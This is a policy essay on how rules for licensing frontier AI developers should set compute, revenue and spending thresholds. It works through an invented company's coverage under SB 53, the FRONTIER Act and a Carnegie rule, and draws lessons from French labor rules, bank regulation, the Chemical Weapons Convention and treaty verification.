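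The look-back window is the past period over which a rule adds up revenue, spending or compute. Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million from July to December, another $900 million from January to June, and little before or after. It has spent $1.8 billion in twelve months but less than $1 billion in either calendar year. A window that moves forward each month, like the FRONTIER Act's 36-month window, would count the full $1.8 billion.

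A forward-looking test counts what a company plans to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule from the Carnegie Endowment applies such a test to spending, and SB 53 applies one to compute. But if a developer starts a training run meant to pass 10^26 operations and abandons it halfway, it can argue that it is no longer a frontier developer, because it has not used that much compute and no longer intends to.

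The FRONTIER Act gives a company a 90-day grace period, starting when it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, to publish its safety framework, hire an auditor and register. SB 53 sets no grace period for its framework, though a company can usually tell by autumn that its revenue for the year will pass $500 million.

None of the three texts has a separate rule for when coverage ends. A company stops meeting their revenue and spending tests once its years of high revenue or spending fall outside the period the tests cover. Coverage under the lowest tier in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act doesn't end this way, because it depends on whether a company "has trained" a frontier model, which stays true for as long as the company exists.

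### Seven years of one company

The invented company in the table starts a training run above 10^26 operations early in year 3. It wins customers, peaks in year 5 and then collapses. It has no affiliates, did nothing before year 1, and earns and spends evenly within each year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | AI research spending | Revenue | Carnegie sample rule | SB 53, large tier | FRONTIER Act, large tier |
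|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.03 | Covered | No | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.3 | Covered | No | Covered from 1 February |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Covered | No | Covered |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | No | Covered | Covered |
| 7 | 0 | 0.1 | No | No | Covered |

The Carnegie rule covers a company that spent more than $1 billion last year or plans to this year. In this example, the company qualifies in year 3 because it plans to spend $1.5 billion, and in year 4 because it meets both tests. In year 5 it plans to spend only $0.8 billion, but it spent $2.5 billion the year before, so it is still covered. In year 6 both figures are below $1 billion, so coverage ends.

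Under SB 53, a company is in the large tier if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $0.5 billion. The company's revenue exceeds that amount only in year 5, when it is $0.9 billion, so the company is in the large tier only in year 6.

The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over the preceding 36 months. These are the sums at the start and end of coverage, in millions of dollars:

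| Date of the check | Revenue over 36 months | Spending over 36 months | Large tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 4 | 0 + 0 + 30 = 30 | 200 + 600 + 1,500 = 2,300 | No |
| 1 February, year 4 | 30 + 25 = 55 | 2,300 + 208 − 17 = 2,492 (rounded) | Yes |
| 1 December, year 7 | 25 + 900 + 200 + 92 = 1,217 | 208 + 800 + 50 + 0 = 1,058 | Yes |
| 1 January, year 8 | 900 + 200 + 100 = 1,200 | 800 + 50 + 0 = 850 | No |

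In February of year 4, the window gains one month of that year's spending, about $208 million, and loses one month of year 1's, about $17 million. The company had already passed the spending test on 1 March of year 3, when its total reached $1.05 billion, so the revenue test alone delayed its entry by eleven months. If it had booked all of year 4's sales in December, it would have entered on 1 January of year 5, and the 90 days would have started then.

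The three rules never all apply in the same year. For licensing, the Carnegie rule starts at the best time, because the company must apply before the big run, but it stops covering the company in year 6, while the model still exists. The FRONTIER Act's large tier begins when the run is probably over. By the time the 90 days end, in early May of year 4, the company has spent more than $3 billion since it was founded. SB 53's heavier duties apply only in a year when the company spends $50 million and trains no large model.

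The sums above use the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and the bill may change. By November Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Counting last year and next year

Many chemicals that can be made into weapons also have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires member states to declare the plant sites that handle more than a set amount. The threshold applies both to what a site handled over a set past period and to what it is expected to handle in the future.

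Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare any site that produced more than 30 tonnes of it in the previous calendar year or expects to in the next. The look-back period is longer for some chemicals that the treaty classes as more dangerous. Thiodiglycol is used in inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. A state must declare any site that produced, processed or consumed more than one tonne of it in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to in the next.

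States declare these plans at least 60 days before the year begins, and past activity within 90 days after the year ends. If a plant later plans more work, the state must declare it at least five days before the work starts.

Suppose the threshold were research spending above $1 billion instead of a number of tonnes. With the one-year look-back, the invented company would have to declare itself from year 2, when it was planning to spend $1.5 billion, until year 5. With the three-year look-back, it would stay on the list through year 7, because its $2.5 billion year would still be one of the previous three.

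Declaring a plant is not the same as asking permission, and five days would be too short to review a training run. But a license could use a similar calendar. Each autumn, developers would list the large runs they planned for the coming year, and a run missing from the list could not start until the regulator had been given a fixed minimum time to review it. Developers would probably list runs they weren't sure about, to keep their options open. That would waste some of the regulator's time, but it is better than having runs come as a surprise.

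### Firms that stay at 49 employees

Companies sometimes change their behavior to avoid crossing a threshold. The best evidence comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information about all their staff to the Labor Ministry.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which means that a graph of the number of firms at each size is a downward-sloping straight line on logarithmic scales. In France the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and drops sharply at 50, then continues at a lower level.

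The researchers combined this pattern with a model in which better managers run bigger firms. In the model, some managers who would otherwise hire more stop at 49 workers. Others go well past 50 but hire fewer than they otherwise would, because each worker now costs more. The researchers estimated this extra cost from the size of the drop in the line beyond the threshold, and found it equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

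The total loss was estimated at 3.4 percent of French GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Much of the difference comes from unemployment. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages without taking on the new duties.

Even a small cost imposed at a size threshold can leave no firms just above it. In one illustrative calculation, duties that begin at 50 employees cost 1 percent of wages plus a fixed amount equal to 7 percent of one worker's wage. No firm in that example has between 50 and 59 employees. For example, a manager who would otherwise employ 55 people earns slightly more by staying at 49.

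The peak at 49 employees appears in French tax records, where employers state their own headcount, but not when researchers reconstruct firm sizes from individual social security records. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number they declare. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, also find that a significant proportion of firms deliberately under-report. Garicano and colleagues allow for measurement error and report that their results hold when they consider ways of evading the rules. Still, if many firms listed at 49 employed 55, French firms gave up less growth than the tax records suggest.

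A developer that avoids an AI license by keeping its training runs below the threshold probably has a weaker model, which is part of the license's purpose. A developer that trains a larger model and underreports the computation it used avoids the license without limiting the model. The French researchers could detect misreporting because a second set of records existed. A regulator would likewise need cloud bills or electricity records to compare with a developer's own count. It could not rely on finding an unusual cluster of figures just below the threshold, because five or ten companies are too few to show such a pattern.

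Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, treat the French rules as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax in every later period above the threshold. A company that has already paid the one-time cost has less reason to shrink back below the threshold. If most of the expense of a license came with the first application, it would deter companies from crossing the threshold but wouldn't push those that had crossed to leave. Yearly audits and fees would give licensed companies a reason each year to get under the threshold.

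### Making the edge less sharp

Introducing duties gradually would give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold. France imposed a long list of duties on firms when they reached 50 employees. A licensing system could instead require developers to declare training runs above 10^25 operations, have their security inspected above 5 × 10^25, and hold a license above 10^26. A company reaching the last threshold would already have done most of the work needed for a license. But it could still be refused one, so some developers would stay just below 10^26 however light the paperwork was.

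Another option is to average spending over several years, which stops one unusual year from changing a company's status but responds slowly to growth. Suppose a rule covered a company whose average research spending over the previous three years exceeded $1 billion. The invented company's average is about $0.77 billion for years 1 to 3 and about $1.53 billion for years 2 to 4. It would first need a license in year 5, two years after its big run began, and would keep needing one through year 7. Averages therefore work well for deciding when a company leaves coverage but badly for deciding when it enters.

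American bank regulators have faced the same difficulty. Under rules that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019, a bank group comes under stricter standards when its total assets average at least $100 billion over four consecutive quarters. The standards stop applying only when its assets are below $100 billion in each of four consecutive quarters. A bank with quarterly assets of $94, $99, $103 and $108 billion averages $101 billion, so the standards apply. If its assets are later $97, $98, $101 and $96 billion, the average is only $98 billion, but the standards still apply because assets exceeded $100 billion in the third quarter.

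Silicon Valley Bank grew too fast for this system. Its parent's assets rose from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. Because of the averaging and transition periods, the group would not have had its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024, and the bank failed in March 2023. It is doubtful that a test would have saved it, but AI companies can grow faster than banks, and a license requirement that took three years to apply would be practically useless.

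The banking rule has one threshold and makes it harder to leave than to enter. A rule can also set a lower threshold for leaving. For example, a company might need a license as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year, and keep needing one until it had spent less than $500 million in each of two consecutive years. The invented company would enter in year 3 and leave at the end of year 7, because it spent $0.8 billion in year 5 and less than $500 million in each of years 6 and 7.

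This also helps companies near the threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer whose annual revenue alternated between $510 million and $490 million would move in or out of the large tier each year, and would have to maintain a safety framework only in alternate years. Dismantling a security team on that schedule would not be sensible, but a company short of money could lawfully do it.

One objection to a slow exit from licensing is that a failing company keeps paying for its license conditions when it can least afford them. This is a reason to tie the costly conditions to activity. For example, an inspector has nothing to inspect in a training hall where training has stopped, so the company shouldn't have to pay for one.

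Regulators can also let companies out by raising a threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official in the Commerce Department to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. The official may raise them but not lower them. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise from then on. If the compute threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a company whose only large model had used 2 × 10^26 would presumably no longer be a frontier developer, which is the closest thing to a way out of the lowest tier. But the official could not lower the compute threshold if better methods made smaller runs dangerous.

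### When a company changes hands

A purchase can move a laboratory into a higher tier almost at once. Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and spent $1.2 billion over three years but earned only $20 million. On 10 June, a software company with $40 billion in revenue buys it. If Congress corrects the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate to include direct owners, the laboratory joins the large tier on 1 July and has 90 days to comply. SB 53 probably has the same effect sooner, because it counts what a developer and its affiliates "collectively had" in the preceding year. However, one could argue that the software company was not an affiliate in that year.

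Mergers between smaller companies raise the question of whether the companies' past spending counts toward the new company's total. If two developers that each spent $600 million last year merge in January, the new company can claim that it has spent nothing itself. The Carnegie rule doesn't mention predecessors. The FRONTIER Act mentions them only where it requires privately held developers to list people who owned 5 percent or more of the developer or "a predecessor" in the past five years, and not in its size tests.

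Splitting a company causes worse problems. Suppose a group moves its laboratory, including the staff, chips and model, into a new company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. The new company hasn't trained anything, while the old one "has trained" a frontier model it no longer owns. Read literally, both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply the basic duties to the old company, which has nothing to report, and not to the new one, at least until it starts a large training run of its own. Further training of the transferred model might be enough to cover the new company, because both texts count the original run when a developer modifies an earlier model.

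Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through arrangements made in bad faith. But a firm might separate its laboratory for reasons unrelated to the license, since investors often want a laboratory separated from a slower business.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its thresholds apply to a plant site, which keeps its record when it is sold. AI research has no such fixed location, but a coverage rule could attach the record to what the work depends on. Whoever takes over the model, the research staff or most of the chips would inherit the full record of compute and spending for the look-back window. If three companies each took one of these, all three would need a license for a while. This would cover too many companies, but the exit rule would release any that did no further work.

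A license should not transfer automatically when a business is sold, because the regulator has assessed only the previous owner's security. American law forbids the transfer of a nuclear reactor's license without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent, and a reactor operator that files for bankruptcy must notify the commission immediately. Similar conditions would suit an AI license, with a deadline for the regulator's decision so that a struggling company doesn't collapse while waiting for approval of a rescue.

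The timing rules in the existing texts look most awkward in a bankruptcy. By year 7 the invented company earns $100 million, spends nothing on research and may well be insolvent. Its model could be its most valuable asset, and its creditors will want the highest price. The FRONTIER Act requires a large frontier developer to file a new disclosure statement no later than the date it transfers a frontier model to another owner. The company would have to file if it sold the model in December of year 7, but in January of year 8 it would no longer be in the large tier and could sell the same model to the same buyer without filing. The buyer would have to file only if it was itself a large frontier developer.

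### Developers that stop training but keep the model

A dormant developer has stopped training but still holds the weights (the parameters) of a trained model. If it also still has chips and staff, a forward-looking test would cover it when it planned another large run. The weights are a danger even if the developer never trains another model. Stored at two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

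SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both include a model's "storage" in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but they require only large developers to publish how they protect their unreleased weights. The invented company would no longer have to do this in California after year 6, or under the federal bill after year 7.

The remaining duty is to report incidents. Under SB 53, a company that discovered in year 7 that someone had copied its model weights would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act covers any unauthorized access to the weights, requires a report within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million a day for developers of every size. This is an improvement, although the report comes after the theft. Under the Carnegie rule, the company would have had no duties since year 5.

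A company that stopped training could give up its training license but keep a cheaper one for holding the model, which would require it to limit access, keep logs and accept occasional inspections. Small companies would find even this expensive, and a bankrupt one couldn't pay for it. While a reactor is still running, American nuclear operators have to provide for the cost of dismantling it. Similarly, a developer could deposit enough money before its first licensed training run to pay for several years of secure storage.

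Custody duties should end at some point. Open-weight models have lately trailed the leaders by four to seven months, so if that continued, anyone could download a model as capable as the company's year 3 model long before year 8. Guarding the old model would then achieve little, and a status that lasts as long as the company exists would cover many harmless, outdated models. The regulator could release a developer from these duties once it found that public models matched all the stored model's abilities, including dangerous ones.

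A developer might also end its duty to guard a model by transferring the weights to a licensed company, which is simple to confirm. It might delete them, but an inspector can't prove that no backup survives, so the regulator would have to rely on a signed statement and a heavy penalty for a false one. It might also try to end the duty by publishing the model. A custody license would have to forbid that without prior approval, because otherwise publishing would be the cheapest way to stop paying for security.

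## Applying one coverage rule in many countries

A national regulator can demand a company's records and punish the company if they are false. Under a treaty, the company's own government might be helping to falsify them, so other members need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting that government.

A criterion works better in a treaty if other states can check it without learning much else. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, partly because inspectors can also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative*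 predicts the same difficulty with AI, since each extra check may expose something valuable.

### What an inspector could check

Training compute leaves the most physical evidence, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. The table below shows what a developer would need to finish a training run in 90 days, using Denain and Wu's middle assumptions about chip speed. It also assumes that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

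| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 52,000 | About 73 megawatts |
| 10^25 | About 5,200 | About 7 megawatts |
| 10^24 | About 520 | About 0.7 megawatts |

Other governments could probably use satellite images and power lines to find a site that draws 73 megawatts, but a site that draws 0.7 megawatts uses no more power than a large office building. A low threshold misses fewer dangerous developers but is much harder to check from outside, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also requires every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need to be able to reach those facilities quickly, for example within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

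A site's chips and power supply indicate how much computing it could do, but a developer can hide a training run within that capacity. A data center with 200,000 chips that serves customers could use about a quarter of the chips to complete a 10^26-operation run in three months. A site with 10,000 chips could do it in 15 months. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that considers a global pause feasible, argues that hiding a run becomes much harder at larger scales. A run well beyond today's largest models would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the developer would have to convince the world that they were all serving customers.

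To learn how a developer used its chips, inspectors need either usage logs or chips that can prove this cryptographically without revealing the developer's methods. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed AI risks for the US government, says in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the cryptographic technology is not ready. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to develop it faster so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. Until it is ready, inspectors could count a site's chips fairly reliably but would mostly depend on the host's logs to learn what the chips were doing.

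Inspectors also need one way to count operations across the number formats that different chips use. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the plain total of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It would count a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers as 2 × 10^26, although the 16-bit equivalent is 10^26.

Revenue is the easiest of the financial criteria to check, because auditors already examine it and foreign customers have records of what they paid. But governments can keep foreign inspectors away from the auditors. For more than a decade, China did not let the American audit regulator inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, although their clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and China agreed to inspections in August 2022. The threat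 worked because the companies wanted American investors, but a private laboratory in Shanghai might not want them.

Research spending is harder to verify. An inspector could read chip invoices, cloud bills and payrolls, but most of the records to check them against would belong to suppliers in the same country. A government that wanted to hide a program could have a state-owned cloud company issue a smaller bill. The inspector could check the bill against the number of chips in use, but then it would be simpler to use that number as the criterion.

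Capability is hardest to verify when the model is closed, because inspectors depend on the developer for access and it could give them a weaker model than its best one. Testing also exposes what the developer most wants to protect. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can significantly change a model's score. They also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This is a problem between states that distrust each other, because a failure is the more informative result but is also easier to fake.

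| Rank | Criterion | What an inspector could check | How a state could mislead the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute | Chips, buildings, power, usage logs | Claim that a training run was serving customers |
| 2 | Revenue | Audited accounts, foreign customers' records | Keep inspectors away from the auditors |
| 3 | Research spending | Invoices, cloud bills, payrolls | Have a friendly supplier charge less |
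| 4 | Capability of closed models | Results of tests on the model | Supply a weaker model |

Open-weight models are an exception. For them capability would come first in the ranking, because any government can test them.

The ranking doesn't account for how well each criterion tracks risk, and revenue tracks it poorly. Compute ranks first mainly because other states can see the chips, and that advantage shrinks if developers learn to build dangerous models with 500 chips.

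### One threshold in many currencies

If a treaty sets its spending threshold in dollars, whether it covers a foreign developer can depend on the exchange rate. Suppose it covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research, and a Chinese company spends 7.1 billion yuan. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the company has spent $1.01 billion and needs a license. At 7.3 yuan, it has spent $973 million and doesn't need one, even though it has done the same work. Using the average exchange rate over the whole period in which spending is measured would reduce these swings. The treaty could also set the threshold in a basket of currencies, as the International Monetary Fund does for its own accounts.

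Prices also differ between countries. Economists compare them using purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both places. Suppose that rate is 3.5 yuan to the dollar, the market rate is 7, and another company spends 4.9 billion yuan on chips and 2.1 billion yuan on salaries.

| Conversion | Chips | Salaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate for everything | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
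| Purchasing power rate for salaries only | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Purchasing power rate for everything | $1.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

It makes the most sense to convert only salaries at the purchasing power rate, because researchers' pay varies by country while chips trade internationally. Export controls can still make chips more expensive in China than in the United States.

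Accounting rules also differ between countries. The international standards that most countries use or imitate require a company to treat some development costs as an asset and spread them over later years, while American rules usually require it to record research and development costs as expenses immediately. A company that spent $1.2 billion, of which $400 million qualified as an asset, would report $800 million of research expense under the international standards and $1.2 billion under American rules. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting spending however a company books it, and a treaty could copy that clause almost word for word.

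Subsidized computing is a more serious problem because the spending may never appear in the developer's accounts. Several Chinese cities give companies vouchers for computing, and India and the EU offer local developers cheap or free access to chips. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, a 10^26 run costs about $225 million at market prices. If a government paid 80 percent, the developer would record only $45 million. An inspector could add back the missing $180 million by valuing the computing at a published reference price, but would need to know how many chip-hours the developer used, so the treaty would then be measuring compute and converting it to dollars.

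### Government and military laboratories

A revenue test would miss a laboratory owned by a ministry. If the laboratory's budget is secret, a spending test would rely on whatever figure the government declared. Chips are the main evidence that other states could look for.

If a national regulator licensed a government laboratory, one part of the government would be giving permission to another. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring states to report their own training runs to the treaty agency on the same terms as companies' runs. Trager and colleagues would exempt military work. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would also let a government move its most advanced research into its defense ministry, and other members would suspect it of having done so.

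Arms control offers two precedents for handling military activities. Under the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government may withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it to power submarines. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no comparable exemption for military sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The host may cover sensitive equipment and put away secret papers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to the suspicion.

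The chemical model suits AI better, since inspectors could count chips without reading the screens. A government would still struggle to explain, without revealing secrets, how a military data center used its chips. It might therefore have to keep large clusters out of its most secret sites, which major military powers would resist.

### Which state issues the license

Suppose a company has its headquarters in Singapore, trains its models in Norway and sells them in Brazil. Existing rules and proposals differ on which government would be responsible for regulating it. Under an approach like the EU's, Brazil would regulate the company because it sells there. Trager and colleagues would make Singapore responsible because the company is based there, even though it trains its models in Norway. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could mean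 both Singapore and Norway, and leaves approval to the treaty agency.

Brazil is the worst choice for applying the rule, because the company might finish training years before it sells anything there. Norway can admit inspectors to the data center and cut off its power. But if the company split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among Norway, Canada and Japan, each country would host only 4 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26. Singapore is best placed to account for all of the company's work, spending and affiliates worldwide.

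Singapore should therefore issue the license, and Norway should let inspectors in and refuse to host a large training run without a license. Brazil should bar unlicensed developers from selling there. A treaty would need to define a developer's home state as the country where the people directing its research are based, because a company can register in a new country within weeks. Shipowners have long registered ships in countries with light rules, and ports now inspect foreign ships partly for that reason.

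The arrangement weakens if one of the three countries stays outside the treaty.

| Country outside the treaty | What the members lose | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore (headquarters) | Access to the company's accounts and worldwide totals | Norway issues the license if the company opens its records for the whole group |
| Norway (training) | Access to the chips | Singapore refuses a license for any run there |
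| Brazil (sales) | Control over sales in Brazil | Singapore licenses the company as before |
| All three | Nearly everything | Members withhold chips and close their own markets |

The case where only Norway is outside is the most worrying. Singapore's refusal would work only if Singapore could find out about the training run, and the company might move its headquarters to Norway too. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to control where advanced chips go. MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to every non-member. Such pressure can be part of a successful treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans members from trading those chemicals with non-members.

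Denying a country chips pressures it to join the licensing system only if joining would restore its access. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that it would keep restricting the most advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China would therefore gain little by joining unless Washington changed that policy.

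Members could instead enforce the rule by controlling access to their markets. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country, and that commercial buyers face penalties if they fail to check the registration. Foreign developers would then have to register to sell there. The same check would let members shut out an unlicensed developer without sending anyone to its offices. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a similar plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits. Neither plan would have much effect on a laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

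A government can also restrict its developers' sales abroad without a treaty. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and how Anthropic then disabled both.

Each country also needs an agency that can judge license applications. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the officials who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. Countries could start with an arrangement like the one for nuclear power in China, where international inspectors work alongside two national bodies. *Local detours on a narrow path* considers this a useful precedent, even though the national bodies are not independent of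 the Communist Party.

### Who may change the thresholds

A treaty takes years to negotiate, and better algorithms would soon make its compute threshold too high. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the responsible official raise thresholds but not lower them. But it would also require the official to set them at the level that best covers dangerous developers, taking account of advances in algorithms, which are the main reason a compute threshold might need to fall. The restriction makes more sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, because inflation gradually lowers their real value.

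The MIRI draft allows its compute thresholds to be tightened or loosened, but its fastest procedure is meant for tightening. If inaction "poses a security risk", the head of the treaty agency can change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change lapses unless an Executive Council of 15 states approves it. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those voting. According to a note to the draft, the limit of 16 chips is "likely still safe for some time yet", which implies that the limit will eventually have to be lowered.

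The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council but no veto. Ten states make a quorum, so six states could vote to impose a lower threshold on the United States or China against its will. Both countries seem very unlikely to accept that, and a threshold that did not apply in either country would miss most frontier developers.

The Montreal Protocol gives large states more protection. Members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical through an "adjustment." If they can't reach consensus, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States ratified the 2016 amendment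 on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, in 2022.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its list of chemicals, or make technical changes to most of its other annexes, without a vote of all members. The executive council of 41 states has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after formal notice. If a member objects, a conference of all members decides. This procedure takes about a year at best. Members first used it to change the list of chemicals after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The new entries took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

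| Text | Who decides | Fastest change | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | One US official, upward only | 180 days | Not applicable |
| MIRI draft treaty | Head of the agency, then a majority of the council | Immediate | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds, with majorities of both groups | About a year, including notice | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All members by silence, otherwise the conference | About a year | No, but it can force a vote |

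Updating the threshold once a year may be too slow for AI, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow fivefold each year. Scholefield and colleagues cite one treaty proposal that would have members review the threshold at least annually, and advice from Heim and Koessler that regulators might need to review it every couple of months.

An AI treaty could combine the MIRI draft's temporary changes with the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. The agency could lower the threshold for a limited period, for example 90 days, and a permanent change would need a majority of the states that host large developers and a majority of those that don't. Changing the threshold would work like an adjustment under the Protocol, while replacing compute with another criterion would need an amendment. Raising the threshold could wait for the ordinary vote, because waiting would slow some developers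 but would not let a dangerous run go ahead.

National law has to allow for these changes too. The US Clean Air Act requires the environmental regulator to speed up its own phase-out of a chemical if the Montreal Protocol's schedule becomes faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, if a treaty lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, the bill would give the American official no power to follow, and Congress would have to pass another law. Harris thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to approve it. If he is wrong, the difficulty of Senate approval is another reason for the original treaty to set the procedure for later changes, so that the Senate votes only once.

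### What lawyers and governments had proposed by late 2026

Researchers have proposed treaties on AI safety since at least 2023, and international lawyers were still arguing for international rules in 2026. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally necessary. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, claim that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

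That claim depends on how much advantage governments expect from a lead in AI. War on the Rocks points out that a government which expects a lead to give it a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to let rivals monitor it, while a government that is behind may welcome monitoring. If both governments expect any lead to be brief, both benefit from warning each other of large training runs. Licensing would go further than warnings, because a developer could be refused permission and the rival government would know about the refusal.

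Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is a reason to prefer criteria that leave evidence during development, such as compute and spending, over tests of a finished model. Countries would still need to agree on a threshold, because constraints and audits don't by themselves determine which developers a treaty should cover.

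The US and Chinese governments had not got that far by the end of November 2026. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to statements from both sides in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually support a capability criterion, but exchanging them doesn't give either country access to the other's models.

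Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so it would not require a military laboratory to declare a training run. The announced results contain no license, threshold or inspection. Trump also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

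Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency measures such as a US-China warning channel may be the minimum common ground between countries, since comprehensive rules could take years. The channel needs one small coverage decision, because each government has to know which laboratories' accidents to report. If the two governments agreed on a list of those laboratories, including military ones, they would have the start of a shared coverage rule.
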